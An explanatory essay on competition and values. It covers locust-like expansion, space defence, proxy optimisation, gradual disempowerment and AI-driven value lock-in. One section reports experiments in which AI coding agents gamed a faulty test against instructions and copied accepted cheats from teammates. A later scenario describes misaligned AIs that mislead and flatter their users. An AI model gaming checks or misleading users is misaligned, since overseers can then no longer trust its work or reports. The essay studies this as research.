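The most familiar disadvantage of good values is that they rule out options open to a ruthless competitor, such as lying, stealing and breaking promises. Honesty has advantages too, because people prefer to deal with those they trust. But a ruthless actor can also be honest when that benefits it, so moral constraints help only if others can tell who is actually bound by them.

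In other cases, good people could copy the strategy, but doing so would defeat their purpose. Suppose the most productive digital workers were ones that suffered. If a competitor who didn't care ran billions of them, people who did care could keep up by doing the same, but they would then be causing the suffering they hoped to use their power to prevent. Carlsmith says the same might be true of tyranny. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but he considers that a small sample for concluding that no harsher system could beat them.

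Good people may also have to protect biological humans. Feeding them would take little energy, since ten billion people using ten kilowatts each would need less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. But they are easy to kill, so an enemy could threaten them with a plague, and the AIs defending them would have to take the threat seriously. An AI that wanted only paperclips could not be threatened this way.

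Even caring whether everyone dies can be a disadvantage. In a hypothetical contest, a generous player scores 3 for winning, 2 if the selfish player wins, and 0 if both are ruined. The selfish player scores 3 for winning and 0 for anything else. The generous player moves first and can concede, wait, or take a gamble with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If the generous player waits, the selfish player has the same options. If both wait, a coin toss decides the winner.

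The selfish player prefers gambling, worth 1.8, to tossing a coin, worth 1.5. So if the generous player waits, the selfish player will gamble, and the generous player can expect only 1.2. Gambling first is worth 1.8 to the generous player and conceding is worth 2, so the generous player concedes. Both players had the same options, and they could in principle have made a binding agreement to toss the coin, but the selfish player had no reason to accept one.

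Some values may be easier to spread than others, whatever their merits. Carlsmith lists this as another possible asymmetry. A good cause with a dull message could lose recruits to a bad cause with a thrilling one. People who care about the truth could use the same rhetorical tricks, but they would then win converts who hadn't been persuaded by the reasons that make the cause good.

Actors who don't stop to think may also get ahead, even if they would regret their choices on reflection. This is a difficulty for the proposal of a long reflection. If one group deliberates for 10,000 years while its neighbours launch probes at close to the speed of light, its own probes will be nearly 10,000 light years behind. That distance is tiny on the scale of the universe, but if both groups start from the same place, the neighbours' probes will still reach every destination first.

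Bad actors can have handicaps too. A tyrant might have a code of honour, or a fragile family to protect. When an audience member raised this point, Carlsmith admitted that his argument is a bit of a cheat, because he can choose the rival from all possible value systems. Some possible value systems probably do have an advantage over ours, but they may never arise. There is therefore most reason to worry where competition itself would produce the dangerous rival.

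### Will competition ever stop shaping values?

Indifference to value drift may be a case of this kind. An actor who doesn't mind what its successors want can skip the effort of checking them, and good actors can't become indifferent without giving up on the future they hoped for. One essayist on an online forum used this to argue more generally that competition may go on shaping values indefinitely.

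The essayist compares three futures. In one, a single AI improves itself until it dominates the world and pursues a fixed goal from then on. In another, many AIs share the economy and each can design successors with exactly its own values, so the initial mixture of values lasts. In the third, which the essayist thinks people neglect, AIs never learn to pass on their values perfectly. Values keep changing as more capable AIs replace older ones, and competition continues to select among those values. The essayist gives this third future a more than 30% chance.

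The evidence is mostly historical. Countries have founded colonies that later broke away, and some of those colonies became very influential. Authoritarian governments work hard to keep their citizens' beliefs the same, yet the most powerful societies today are not the ones that work hardest at it. Selection would favour whatever degree of fidelity to a lineage's values spread best, and that may be less than perfect. It wouldn't favour complete carelessness about those values, since a lineage whose descendants had nothing in common with it would hardly have survived.

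One reader objected that AIs capable of dismantling stars could check a successor many times over using a negligible share of their energy, and that later checks would be even easier once an AI had worked out how to state its values clearly. The essayist replied that the minds being checked would grow along with the minds checking them, so a superintelligence that could probably align a human-sized mind in five minutes might have much more trouble with another superintelligence.

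If checking uses up only a small share of growth, selection against careful AIs is very slow. Suppose careless AIs grow by 3% a year and careful ones by 2.997%, because checking uses up a thousandth of their growth. After 10,000 years, the ratio of careless to careful would have risen by only about a third, and the economy would have run out of atoms long before then. Speeding everything up wouldn't help the careless AIs, because growth would also end sooner. Carelessness could take over only if checking continued to use up a large share of growth, or if competition continued in some form after growth stopped.

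We can't tell from historical examples which it will be, because no parent country could inspect its colonists' minds. The 30% figure is best treated as a reason not to assume perfect copying. If the essayist is right, the strategy-stealing assumption fails in its most ambitious form, because an AI can't spend billions of years gathering resources for human values if it doesn't keep those values. But rivals with fanatical goals would also have trouble keeping theirs. The essayist guesses that a future run by AIs whose values change in this way would be about 10% as good as one in which humans stayed in control, which is poor but much better than a future devoted to making paperclips.

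### Racing a locust

Carlsmith regards locust-like values as the most worrying case. Suppose settlers reach a new galaxy and find that burning all of it would let them travel to the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something would refuse, even an AI that wanted to turn it into paperclips, but settlers with locust-like values would burn it and leave.

Suppose a good civilisation and a locust civilisation start in neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, spread in every direction, and keep whatever they reach first. If the locusts spread 1% faster, they overtake the good settlers within 250 million light years, even on the good settlers' own side. Ignoring the expansion of space, the good settlers end up with a sphere about 250 million light years across. If the reachable region extends for 10 billion light years in each direction, that sphere is about two millionths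 of its volume.

Giving a probe good values would add very little to its load, because it will carry an AI and an enormous library of technical knowledge anyway, and the only addition would be the instruction to build something worthwhile at the end. If the extra load slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, then over 10 billion light years it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, or less than four days of travel, and random delays would have a far larger effect.

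So the outcome depends on whether burning a galaxy makes settlers much faster. Nothing can travel faster than light, so if the good settlers already travelled at 99.999% of its speed, locusts could be at most 0.001% faster, and the good settlers in the example would keep nearly half of the reachable region.

The energy required is modest. A one-tonne probe at that speed has about 2 × 10^22 joules of kinetic energy, which the Sun gives off in about 50 millionths of a second. Stopping is harder, because the probe has to carry its own fuel for braking. With a perfect antimatter engine, each tonne that arrived would need about 450 tonnes at launch, and launching that much would take about a fortieth of a second of the Sun's output. Real engines would be much worse, but even a full second of the Sun's output is tiny compared with the resources of a whole galaxy.

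Dust may be a bigger obstacle. At 99.999% of light speed, a speck weighing a millionth of a gram would hit the probe with the energy of nearly five tonnes of TNT. If dust kept practical speeds well below light speed, locusts might gain a real advantage by burning more fuel to carry heavier shields, or by sending so many probes that a few got through. Toughness was valuable for the same reason in Hanson's model of colonists racing for empty oases.

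Good settlers could also burn galaxies for as long as the race lasted and then stop. The race will end because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. This strategy would preserve their share of the last galaxies but not the galaxies they burned on the way, so it works well only if most of the burning comes early or brings little benefit.

### Can settlers keep what they reach?

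Locusts might also attack galaxies that other people have already settled. Whether they would succeed depends on defence dominance, the condition in which holding territory is much cheaper than seizing it. In the comments under Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, one reader put the probability of defence dominance at about 80% and concluded that letting locusts loose would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The calculation is:

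expected loss = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

The commenter's reason is that things in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources. Whoever arrives first can use a small part of the local resources for defence, and an attacker would need far more to overcome that defence.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a fuller argument in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, though he warns that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about details. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours went through the argument in an episode recorded in March 2026. Millidge imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each making full use of its stars.

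The attackers could combine the light of their stars into lasers that would blow the Earth apart in milliseconds, without warning. But they would see their targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit a star or a planet, but they would almost certainly miss a habitat that changed course at random. A civilisation made up of billions of these habitats would be very hard to destroy, and Millidge compares attacking one to trying to "punch holes in a fog".

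Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they are slower than light. At 90% of light speed, they would give defenders who saw the launch more than 250,000 years' warning, and a small sideways push would make them miss. Invaders would be at the greatest disadvantage. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge explaining that they must bring all their fuel for slowing down, since nobody at the destination will help them stop.

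Wiblin concludes that conquerors would lose more than they gained, so even an AI that wanted only paperclips would do better not to attack. But he makes an exception for attackers who value destruction for its own sake, and locusts come close to that. Carlsmith imagines them building weapons gladly, so the resources a war used up wouldn't deter them.

Civilisations with good values may still defeat "locusts", civilisations that burn their own galaxies to expand faster. If an attack takes a thousand times as many resources as the defence that stops it, a civilisation that puts 1% of its resources into defence could hold out against an enemy with ten times its total resources. Locusts that had already burned their own galaxies would also have little left to attack with.

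*Colder Wars*, an essay on Gwern.net, disputes that defence would win, arguing that deterrence won't work in space and pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Millidge's argument is much more persuasive for civilisations that have already spread out and prepared than for one that still lives on a single planet, whose position an enemy could predict for millions of years. The 80% commenter also suggested that the most efficient structures for using a star's energy may be too large to dodge an attack, so mature civilisations might have to give up much of what they could produce to stay safe.

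The step from an 80% chance of defence dominance to an expected loss of 20% has a gap, because defence dominance also protects locusts. If they reach most of the empty galaxies first, nobody will be able to take those galaxies back. If *q* is the share of value lost in the race for empty space when defence is dominant, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.8*q*. This equals the commenter's 20% if *q* is zero, but rises to 60% if locusts claim half of everything. The commenter did list a race to launch probes as a separate danger.

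The same commenter worried about vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If somebody could trigger it, a group with very few resources could ruin the future for everyone, and no ordinary defence would help. The commenter gave around a 40% chance that this is possible, based on what the best-informed people had told them.

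Physicists could answer much of this by working out how fast a probe can safely travel through dust, how far it can go before it must stop and build another, and whether a galaxy's worth of fuel improves on a star's. They would also need to know what resources defenders need to detect and deflect an attack, and whether vacuum decay is possible. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defence will win, and their confidence surprises him. The numbers above suggest that a 1% advantage from burning galaxies is unlikely if probes can survive at close to light speed, though nobody has shown that they can.

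Nobody is likely to build a locust on purpose, but Carlsmith argues that values can move towards locust-like ones gradually. An agent that begins to want power or growth for its own sake may compete slightly better than one that wants them only as a means, so selection would favour the change. This makes half-locusts a more realistic danger than pure locusts. Preventing them from the start would mean restricting competition from above, which has its own dangers. Aliens might also have locust-like values, though Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that we will never meet any.

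### Would a world of pure competition be worthless?

Carlsmith thinks the winners of unrestrained competition may be less like grey goo, mindless machinery copying itself forever, than writers who fear such competition often assume. The winners would need spaceships, and to beat intelligent rivals they would probably have to be extremely intelligent themselves and keep learning. He allows that a simple blight might spread without much intelligence, just as viruses can kill people today.

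Consciousness may have a better chance of surviving competition than Bostrom's scenarios suggest. Nobody knows whether any mind that models itself and the world in enough detail is conscious, or whether consciousness depends on some special feature of animal brains. In the first case, competition would preserve consciousness because it preserves intelligence. In the second, a more efficient design might lack consciousness.

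Carlsmith is less hopeful about most other good things. Locusts would have preferences and sometimes satisfy them, but it's unclear whether this would involve any pleasure. He doesn't find missiles and factories especially beautiful, though they are well designed, which counts against the view that beauty is just good design, as in a gazelle. Cooperation would survive wherever it was advantageous, but kindness to someone too weak to return a favour isn't, so it might well disappear.

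A world of locusts might at least be varied, because which design is most competitive depends on the environment. In Carlsmith's example, a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Such a world might therefore look like an ecosystem, with new strategies constantly replacing old ones, instead of endless copies of one machine. Those who dislike the paperclip future mainly because it is monotonous should find this a little better.

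Some people have gone further and welcomed such a world. The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin saw evolution as a movement towards God, with complexity, consciousness and love growing together until they reach what he called the Omega Point. The philosopher Nick Land thinks capitalism is already heading towards the pursuit of power and intelligence for their own sake. One of Carlsmith's readers was more sympathetic to locusts than most, and thought the right amount of long-run competition was probably far higher than people find comfortable.

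Teilhard's view requires goodness and power to go together however strongly competition selects for power. But they may go together only while the powerful need other people, as with Alexander's coffee plantation. A market also serves whoever has the money, as Carlsmith told another questioner, so if the customers are unconscious machines that buy staples, a flourishing market will produce a great many staples.

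The result could also be worse than worthless. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* describes how a powerful AI might run vast numbers of simple internal programs that resemble pain in our own brains closely enough to suffer. An AI competing for power would have no reason to stop running them if they were useful. The essay gives roughly a 70% probability that human or post-human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevented, not counting happiness. That estimate covers humane futures as well as locust ones, so it doesn't show how much of the suffering would be due to competition. But creatures that compete without concern for suffering have no reason to prevent it unless it gets in their way.

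Carlsmith compares the locust future to nature today, which some people love and others find horrifying. He thinks unlimited competition is likely enough to turn out very badly that we shouldn't just let it run.

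## How do markets, states and measured targets come to work against people?

Even an organisation with no rivals can wear away things people care about if it pursues a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as profit or clicks. For example, exam results are a fair guide to how well pupils understand a subject, so a government may reward schools for good results. Teachers then spend more time on exam technique, and the results improve while becoming a worse guide to understanding. Social scientists call this Goodhart's law or Campbell's law. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) says that universities which judge researchers by how many papers they publish get more papers, many of them redundant or preliminary.

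The damage in these cases is limited. Pupils who cram for an exam still learn something, and a new education minister can change the exam. Proxies are more dangerous when somebody can pursue them much harder, or when nobody can replace them.

### When does a proxy do serious damage?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when pursuing an incomplete target must eventually leave people worse off. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person has to work through a robot and can give it a target that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world bit by bit to maximise its score on that target.

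Two attributes are enough to show the problem. Let *a* be the advertising revenue of a video service and *b* the well-being of its users, and suppose that:

utility = ln *a* + ln *b*, where *a* + *b* can be at most 10

Because of the logarithms, an extra unit of either attribute is worth less the more of it there already is, and utility falls without limit as either approaches zero. The service starts at (2, 2), with six units of its budget unused. The robot's target is *a* alone.

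| Revenue *a* | Well-being *b* | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.6 | 0.4 | 1.35 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At first the robot only uses idle resources, and utility doubles. From (8, 2) onwards it can raise revenue, *a*, only by cutting well-being, *b*. This lowers utility from the start, because a little more well-being is by then worth about four times as much as the same amount of revenue. But utility stays above its original level until *a* reaches about 9.58, so anyone who only compared it with that level would see nothing wrong until most of the users' well-being had gone.

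Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers choose revenue and engagement as the target. Utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting level. This happens whichever two attributes they choose.

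The main theorem in the paper shows that any target that leaves something out will have this effect, whatever route the robot takes, if two conditions hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach at least that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- At least one attribute missing from the target can fall low enough.

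If the missing attribute can fall far enough, the robot will then end up at or below any given level of utility, however low.

These conditions don't always hold. If the law stopped *b* from falling below 1, the robot would finish at (9, 1), where utility is 2.20, still higher than at the start. If utility were *a* + *b*, trading one attribute for the other would do no harm, and the robot would raise the total from 4 to 10. So the theorem gives reason to worry about things that people can't do without and that nobody has protected with a minimum.

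Later research also suggests that some proxies are much safer than others. In one study listed in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Gao and colleagues (2022) trained language models to give answers that would score well with a smaller model, which stood in for human raters. The answers improved and then got worse, but a larger stand-in, or one with more training data, delayed the decline. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that pushing a proxy to extremes is more likely to backfire when very large gaps between the proxy and the real goal are more common.

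Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two repairs. First, the robot could leave everything outside its target as it was, which in the small example means stopping at (8, 2). But its designers would have to know what to leave alone, and they are most likely to forget the same things they left out of the target. The second repair is to keep changing the target. At (8, 2) the owner could tell the robot to pursue *b* instead, and then stop it at (5, 5), where utility reaches its maximum of 3.22.

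This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to give it a new target. A bad proxy therefore leads to lock-in only if people can no longer replace it.

### Cheating agents and solved problems

Heylighen doubts that today's language models are much like this robot. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they pick up many values that nobody wrote into a target. If that is right, they should often notice when a test no longer measures what its designer wanted, and care about the difference.

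Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether AI agents cheat on such tests and whether they learn to cheat from one another. The 17 preregistered experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. As Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026) explains, the agents worked on programming exercises that included a faulty automated test. Their instructions told them not to get round it, and they could report the fault instead. These are the results from several of the experiments:

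| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, but a statement that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which the system had accepted | 94% |
| A new task, after an earlier one with no teammates' work to see | 32% |
| A new task, after an earlier one with an accepted cheat | 70% |

Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so we can't fully explain the copying by saying that they took an accepted cheat as a sign of what was really wanted, as a new employee might. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every improper solution, and 59 of 172 agents still cheated. Most organisations rely on rejecting bad work to stop people gaming a measured target, but here that was not enough once other agents had seen the trick.

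In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After Vaid planted one violation, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, though warnings from honest agents limited the spread of cheating.

Most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, and all of them used programming exercises, so they don't show how often this happens in real companies. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. People who run teams of agents can therefore reduce the problem by choosing the model carefully and making sure honest agents' warnings reach the others.

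Mathematicians have complained about a different proxy, the solving of famous problems. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration, which signatory Terence Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field a week earlier. The medallists accept that AI can do this, but they object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

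Solving problems used to be a good proxy for progress in mathematics. Someone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing those ideas, simplifying them and turning them into textbook chapters. Supervisors also gave students problems to develop their skills. An AI can produce a proof without any of this, and its owners may announce the result before anybody has worked out what is new in it.

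The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but not everyone agreed with it. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen accepts that understanding is what matters, but points out that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, took decades and fills thousands of pages. An AI's proof may also take many mathematicians to interpret, and Nguyen doesn't think that is necessarily a flaw.

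The medallists offer no evidence that understanding has already declined, and a proof that nobody has understood this year can still be studied next year. Their concern about students is harder to answer. If young people stop training because a machine will always prove things first, eventually nobody may be able to interpret the proofs.

### Why have institutions served people at all?

No one person can change the target for a whole economy the way a minister can change an exam. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. These systems also can't function without people, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may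 matter more than the steering, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

The economy depends on people for their work and for the spending their wages allow. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Shops stock coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because they can do useful work. If AI does that work more cheaply, firms that keep employing people will lose business to firms that don't. The change may start before AI can do the work, since firms and students have little reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace soon.

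Ideas have also depended on people. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting creed could be. But if AI systems write, recommend and read much of what a culture produces, an idea can spread because it suits those systems. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney widely online, those texts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

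States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights, and in South Korea and Taiwan such investment helped turn autocracies into democracies within two generations. Even a dictator needs police officers to obey orders, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd, especially one with their relatives in it.

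Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove all these forms of dependence, and that the losses would reinforce one another. Influence between institutions can work for or against the public, so the state may not correct the market, and public opinion may not correct the state, although people often assume they will. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and attitudes to smoking.

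All of this could happen without any AI seeking power. Each AI could do exactly what its owner asked, while every owner handed over a little more work because the AI was cheaper or faster.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In the mild case, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well but have less and less influence over where society is going. They compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little power within modern states. In the severe case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

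### A state that lives on AI profits

If a country's total income is 100 and workers earn 60 of it, a 30% tax on all income raises 30, of which workers pay 18. If AI then raises total income to 1,000 while the workers' share falls to 10%, workers earn 100 in total, two-thirds more than before, but pay only 30 of the 300 raised in tax. Their share of tax revenue has fallen from 60% to 10%.

Few workers would protest at this stage, since their pay has gone up. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models public finances in the European Union and has a similar result in its baseline case, where automation raises output and wages but lowers labour's share of income. People could therefore lose much of their bargaining power while they feel prosperous.

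Kulveit and colleagues expect wages to fall later, as AI takes over the remaining tasks. The government could then support people with money from AI companies. This would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse, because citizens would depend on the state for their income and the state would no longer need their taxes. Ministers would have to worry more about the companies that funded it. Those companies could spend part of their profits on lobbying and on winning over the public. If people protested, the government might be able to use machines to police them.

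A different tax might bring in more money. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses research showing that companies can avoid taxes on their profits by moving the profits elsewhere. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reports a proposal by Korinek and Lockwood to rely on consumption taxes while labour's share of income is falling, though these taxes may fail once AI does nearly everything. But whatever the government taxes, people who live on benefits still depend on the government to pay them. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* also covers the idea of giving every citizen shares in the companies. This would help more, because the income would belong to the citizens by right, though they would still need courts and a government that respected that right.

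Countries that live on oil are the closest thing we have to a test of how governments behave when they don't need to tax their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, and their theory is that such rulers don't need to consult the people and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this theory to argue that governments should tax AI soon, before they lose the incentive to care about their citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are fairly rich, and their governments have spent a great deal on their citizens while giving them little say in politics, which is much closer to relative disempowerment.

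The statistical evidence on whether oil wealth weakens democracy is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry from foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends heavily on whether the money goes directly to the state.

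Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil, and it has stayed one. So income from something other than people's work doesn't destroy good institutions by itself, though it may help rulers who already face few checks. This is some reassurance for established democracies. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, hospitals and army. An AI-run state might not need its people for these jobs, so we can't learn from oil states what happens when a state stops depending on its people in every way at once.

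Retired people are another partial exception to the theory. Most no longer work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. Votes can evidently protect people who contribute little to the economy, at least while the state still needs human cooperation to run.

### Would owners, voters or AI advisers stop it?

The main critical reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, begins by arguing that if AI does all the work and can't own property, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs did earn wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to little more than the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. It adds that human owners would still decide what the economy produced. They would also remain the main customers for culture, and would be unlikely to pay for ideas that were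 ruining them.

This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power. It is weaker for people who own nothing, and even owners can get richer while their share of a fast-growing economy shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and lost much of their power to entrepreneurs. Owners who let AI invest for them might do better than the aristocracy did if the AI put their money into the right new companies early enough.

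*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose their influence, but expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. It rates a future in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but everyone is still disempowered as about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That estimate is a guess, but the reasoning behind it seems sound, since a few dozen powerful people have strong reasons to protect themselves.

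This is little comfort to anyone worried about lock-in, because if a few dozen people hold all the power, the values that shape the future already come from far fewer people than before. Whether that narrowing lasts depends on whether those people can be removed and what they do about their successors.

Voters might act before it got that far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only the feedback that makes things worse, as if society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Past technologies provoked organised resistance, such as the Luddites' attacks on power looms in 1811 and 1812. US screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

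Jedlička is right that the argument needs an account of politics, but resistance doesn't always succeed. The looms stayed, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Resistance can also weaken over time. In the country described above, a general strike would threaten 60% of the government's tax income at the beginning but 10% later on, even if it had no effect on the companies' profits. A gradual process gives people time to understand what is happening, which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes as a reason to deal with the problems as they emerge. But people have the most power early in that process, before most of them have noticed anything wrong.

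Advice from AI could shorten that delay. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines leaders with truthful, superintelligent assistants that would tell them they were heading for disaster. The leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement, and their repeated dealings with each other would make cooperation easier. If everyone had such an assistant, ordinary citizens could also find out which policies hurt them and organise against those policies.

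How much this helps depends on whom the AI serves. The most powerful aligned systems will probably serve companies and governments. An AI that faithfully serves a tax ministry has no particular reason to help citizens resist it. People can also ignore good advice. The heads of AI companies already describe the race between their companies as dangerous, but they continue it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the strongest case for the opposing view. In its scenario, about twenty leading AI companies belong to several competing blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who let their AIs act freely gain an advantage over more careful people, and adopt beliefs that make this seem reasonable, such as that nobody can judge whether an AI's projects are worthwhile. Careful people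 keep some control through their investments but become a shrinking minority.

This story is more convincing than one where nobody sees the danger. It relies on somewhat misaligned AIs that pursue their own projects and mislead their users. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that such a state would last, because people would set millions of very capable AIs to work on alignment, and the problem would probably either get solved or turn into something worse. But if customers don't want truthful AI, better alignment techniques won't be enough to make them buy it.

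### When is it too late to change course?

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models how a recoverable mistake becomes permanent. AI systems that compete for attention keep drawing governments towards the latest visible crisis. Each crisis takes money and staff away from long-term work, so experts leave and officials hand more decisions to AI. Once human capacity falls below a threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any government is willing to spend. In Sahoo's simulation the process takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if there are formal ways to challenge AI decisions and important problems are guaranteed a minimum level of attention.

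Those dates aren't forecasts. A simpler example shows where such numbers can come from. Suppose an agency has 100 analysts, needs at least 40 to train newcomers, and loses 5% of its staff each year without replacing them. It would fall to 40 after about 18 years, or about 36 if the loss rate were halved. If the agency replaced everyone who left, it would never reach that point. So Sahoo's claim that ordinary safeguards only delay the outcome is true if they slow the loss without stopping it. Sahoo's proposals, such as protected budgets for long-term work and decisions that officials must make without AI, aim to stop it.

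The threshold is still useful because it helps separate bad policy from lock-in. A government that judges schools by exam results or taxes AI companies too lightly is making a mistake that its successor can correct. So is a government that lets AI draft most of its laws, as long as voters can replace that government and enough people still understand the laws to write better ones. Such policies may last for decades without becoming permanent.

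The situation is different when people who want a change can no longer force one. Iran in 1978 was an oil state with a large army, and its ruler did not depend on taxpayers, but he did depend on oil workers and soldiers. The oil workers' strike cut off exports, and the army's commanders finally declared it neutral. The monarchy fell in February 1979. A ruler with automated oil fields and an automated army would not have depended on either group.

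By this test, disempowerment is still reversible when people have lost their wages and live on benefits, as long as elections decide who controls the police and the army. Automating the security forces is the most dangerous step, since it removes the last resort people have kept even under dictators. It would be much less dangerous in a country where courts, parliament and several independent groups of people all had to approve the use of force and could switch the machines off.

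Even then, the loss might be confined to one country. Kulveit and colleagues fear a "global and permanent" outcome, but Jedlička points out that the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently and will probably continue to. A country that kept its people in charge would preserve values that had lost power elsewhere, and could show others how to restore them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that it would also be poorer and weaker than countries that had handed more over to AI. The drift would become global only if such countries gave in to the pressure to hand over more themselves, or if stronger neighbours overran them.

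## Do AI systems already freeze the beliefs and values of their users?

Elections, strikes and courts can undo a bad change only if enough people want it undone, and AI may affect what people want. Companies train language models on what people write and on how people rate the models' answers. Hundreds of millions of users then talk to those models every week, and some change their minds. What these users write next can become training data for later models. If each round makes people's opinions a little more alike, or makes people a little more attached to the views they already hold, values could stop changing even in a country with working elections.

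The political scientist Carl Öhman, in *AI isn't the future, it will trap us in the past*, fears "a tyranny of the past over the present". Öhman thinks this would be dangerous even if the AI were unbiased and made people better off, because people would lose their capacity to begin something new. The essay gives no measurements, but other researchers have tried to model the loop and find it in data.

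### Evidence that comes back stronger

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, imagine a group of people who want to know some fixed number. At each step everyone takes a measurement with some random error and then consults an AI, which forms its own estimate by combining everyone's beliefs. Each person has two beliefs. The private belief is the average of their own measurements. The aggregate belief combines this average with the AI's latest answer, giving more weight to whichever comes with more confidence:

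total confidence = confidence from own measurements + trust × the AI's last stated confidence

Qiu and colleagues record how much each party trusts every other party in a table called the *trust matrix*. An entry of 0 means one party ignores another, 1 means it takes the other's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means it gives that confidence a tenth of the weight. In their main example, people don't talk to each other. The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂.

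People in the model mistake the AI's answer for independent evidence, though it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. They count those opinions twice, the AI learns the result, and they count it again. If N is the number of people plus the AI, the process gets out of hand above this threshold:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

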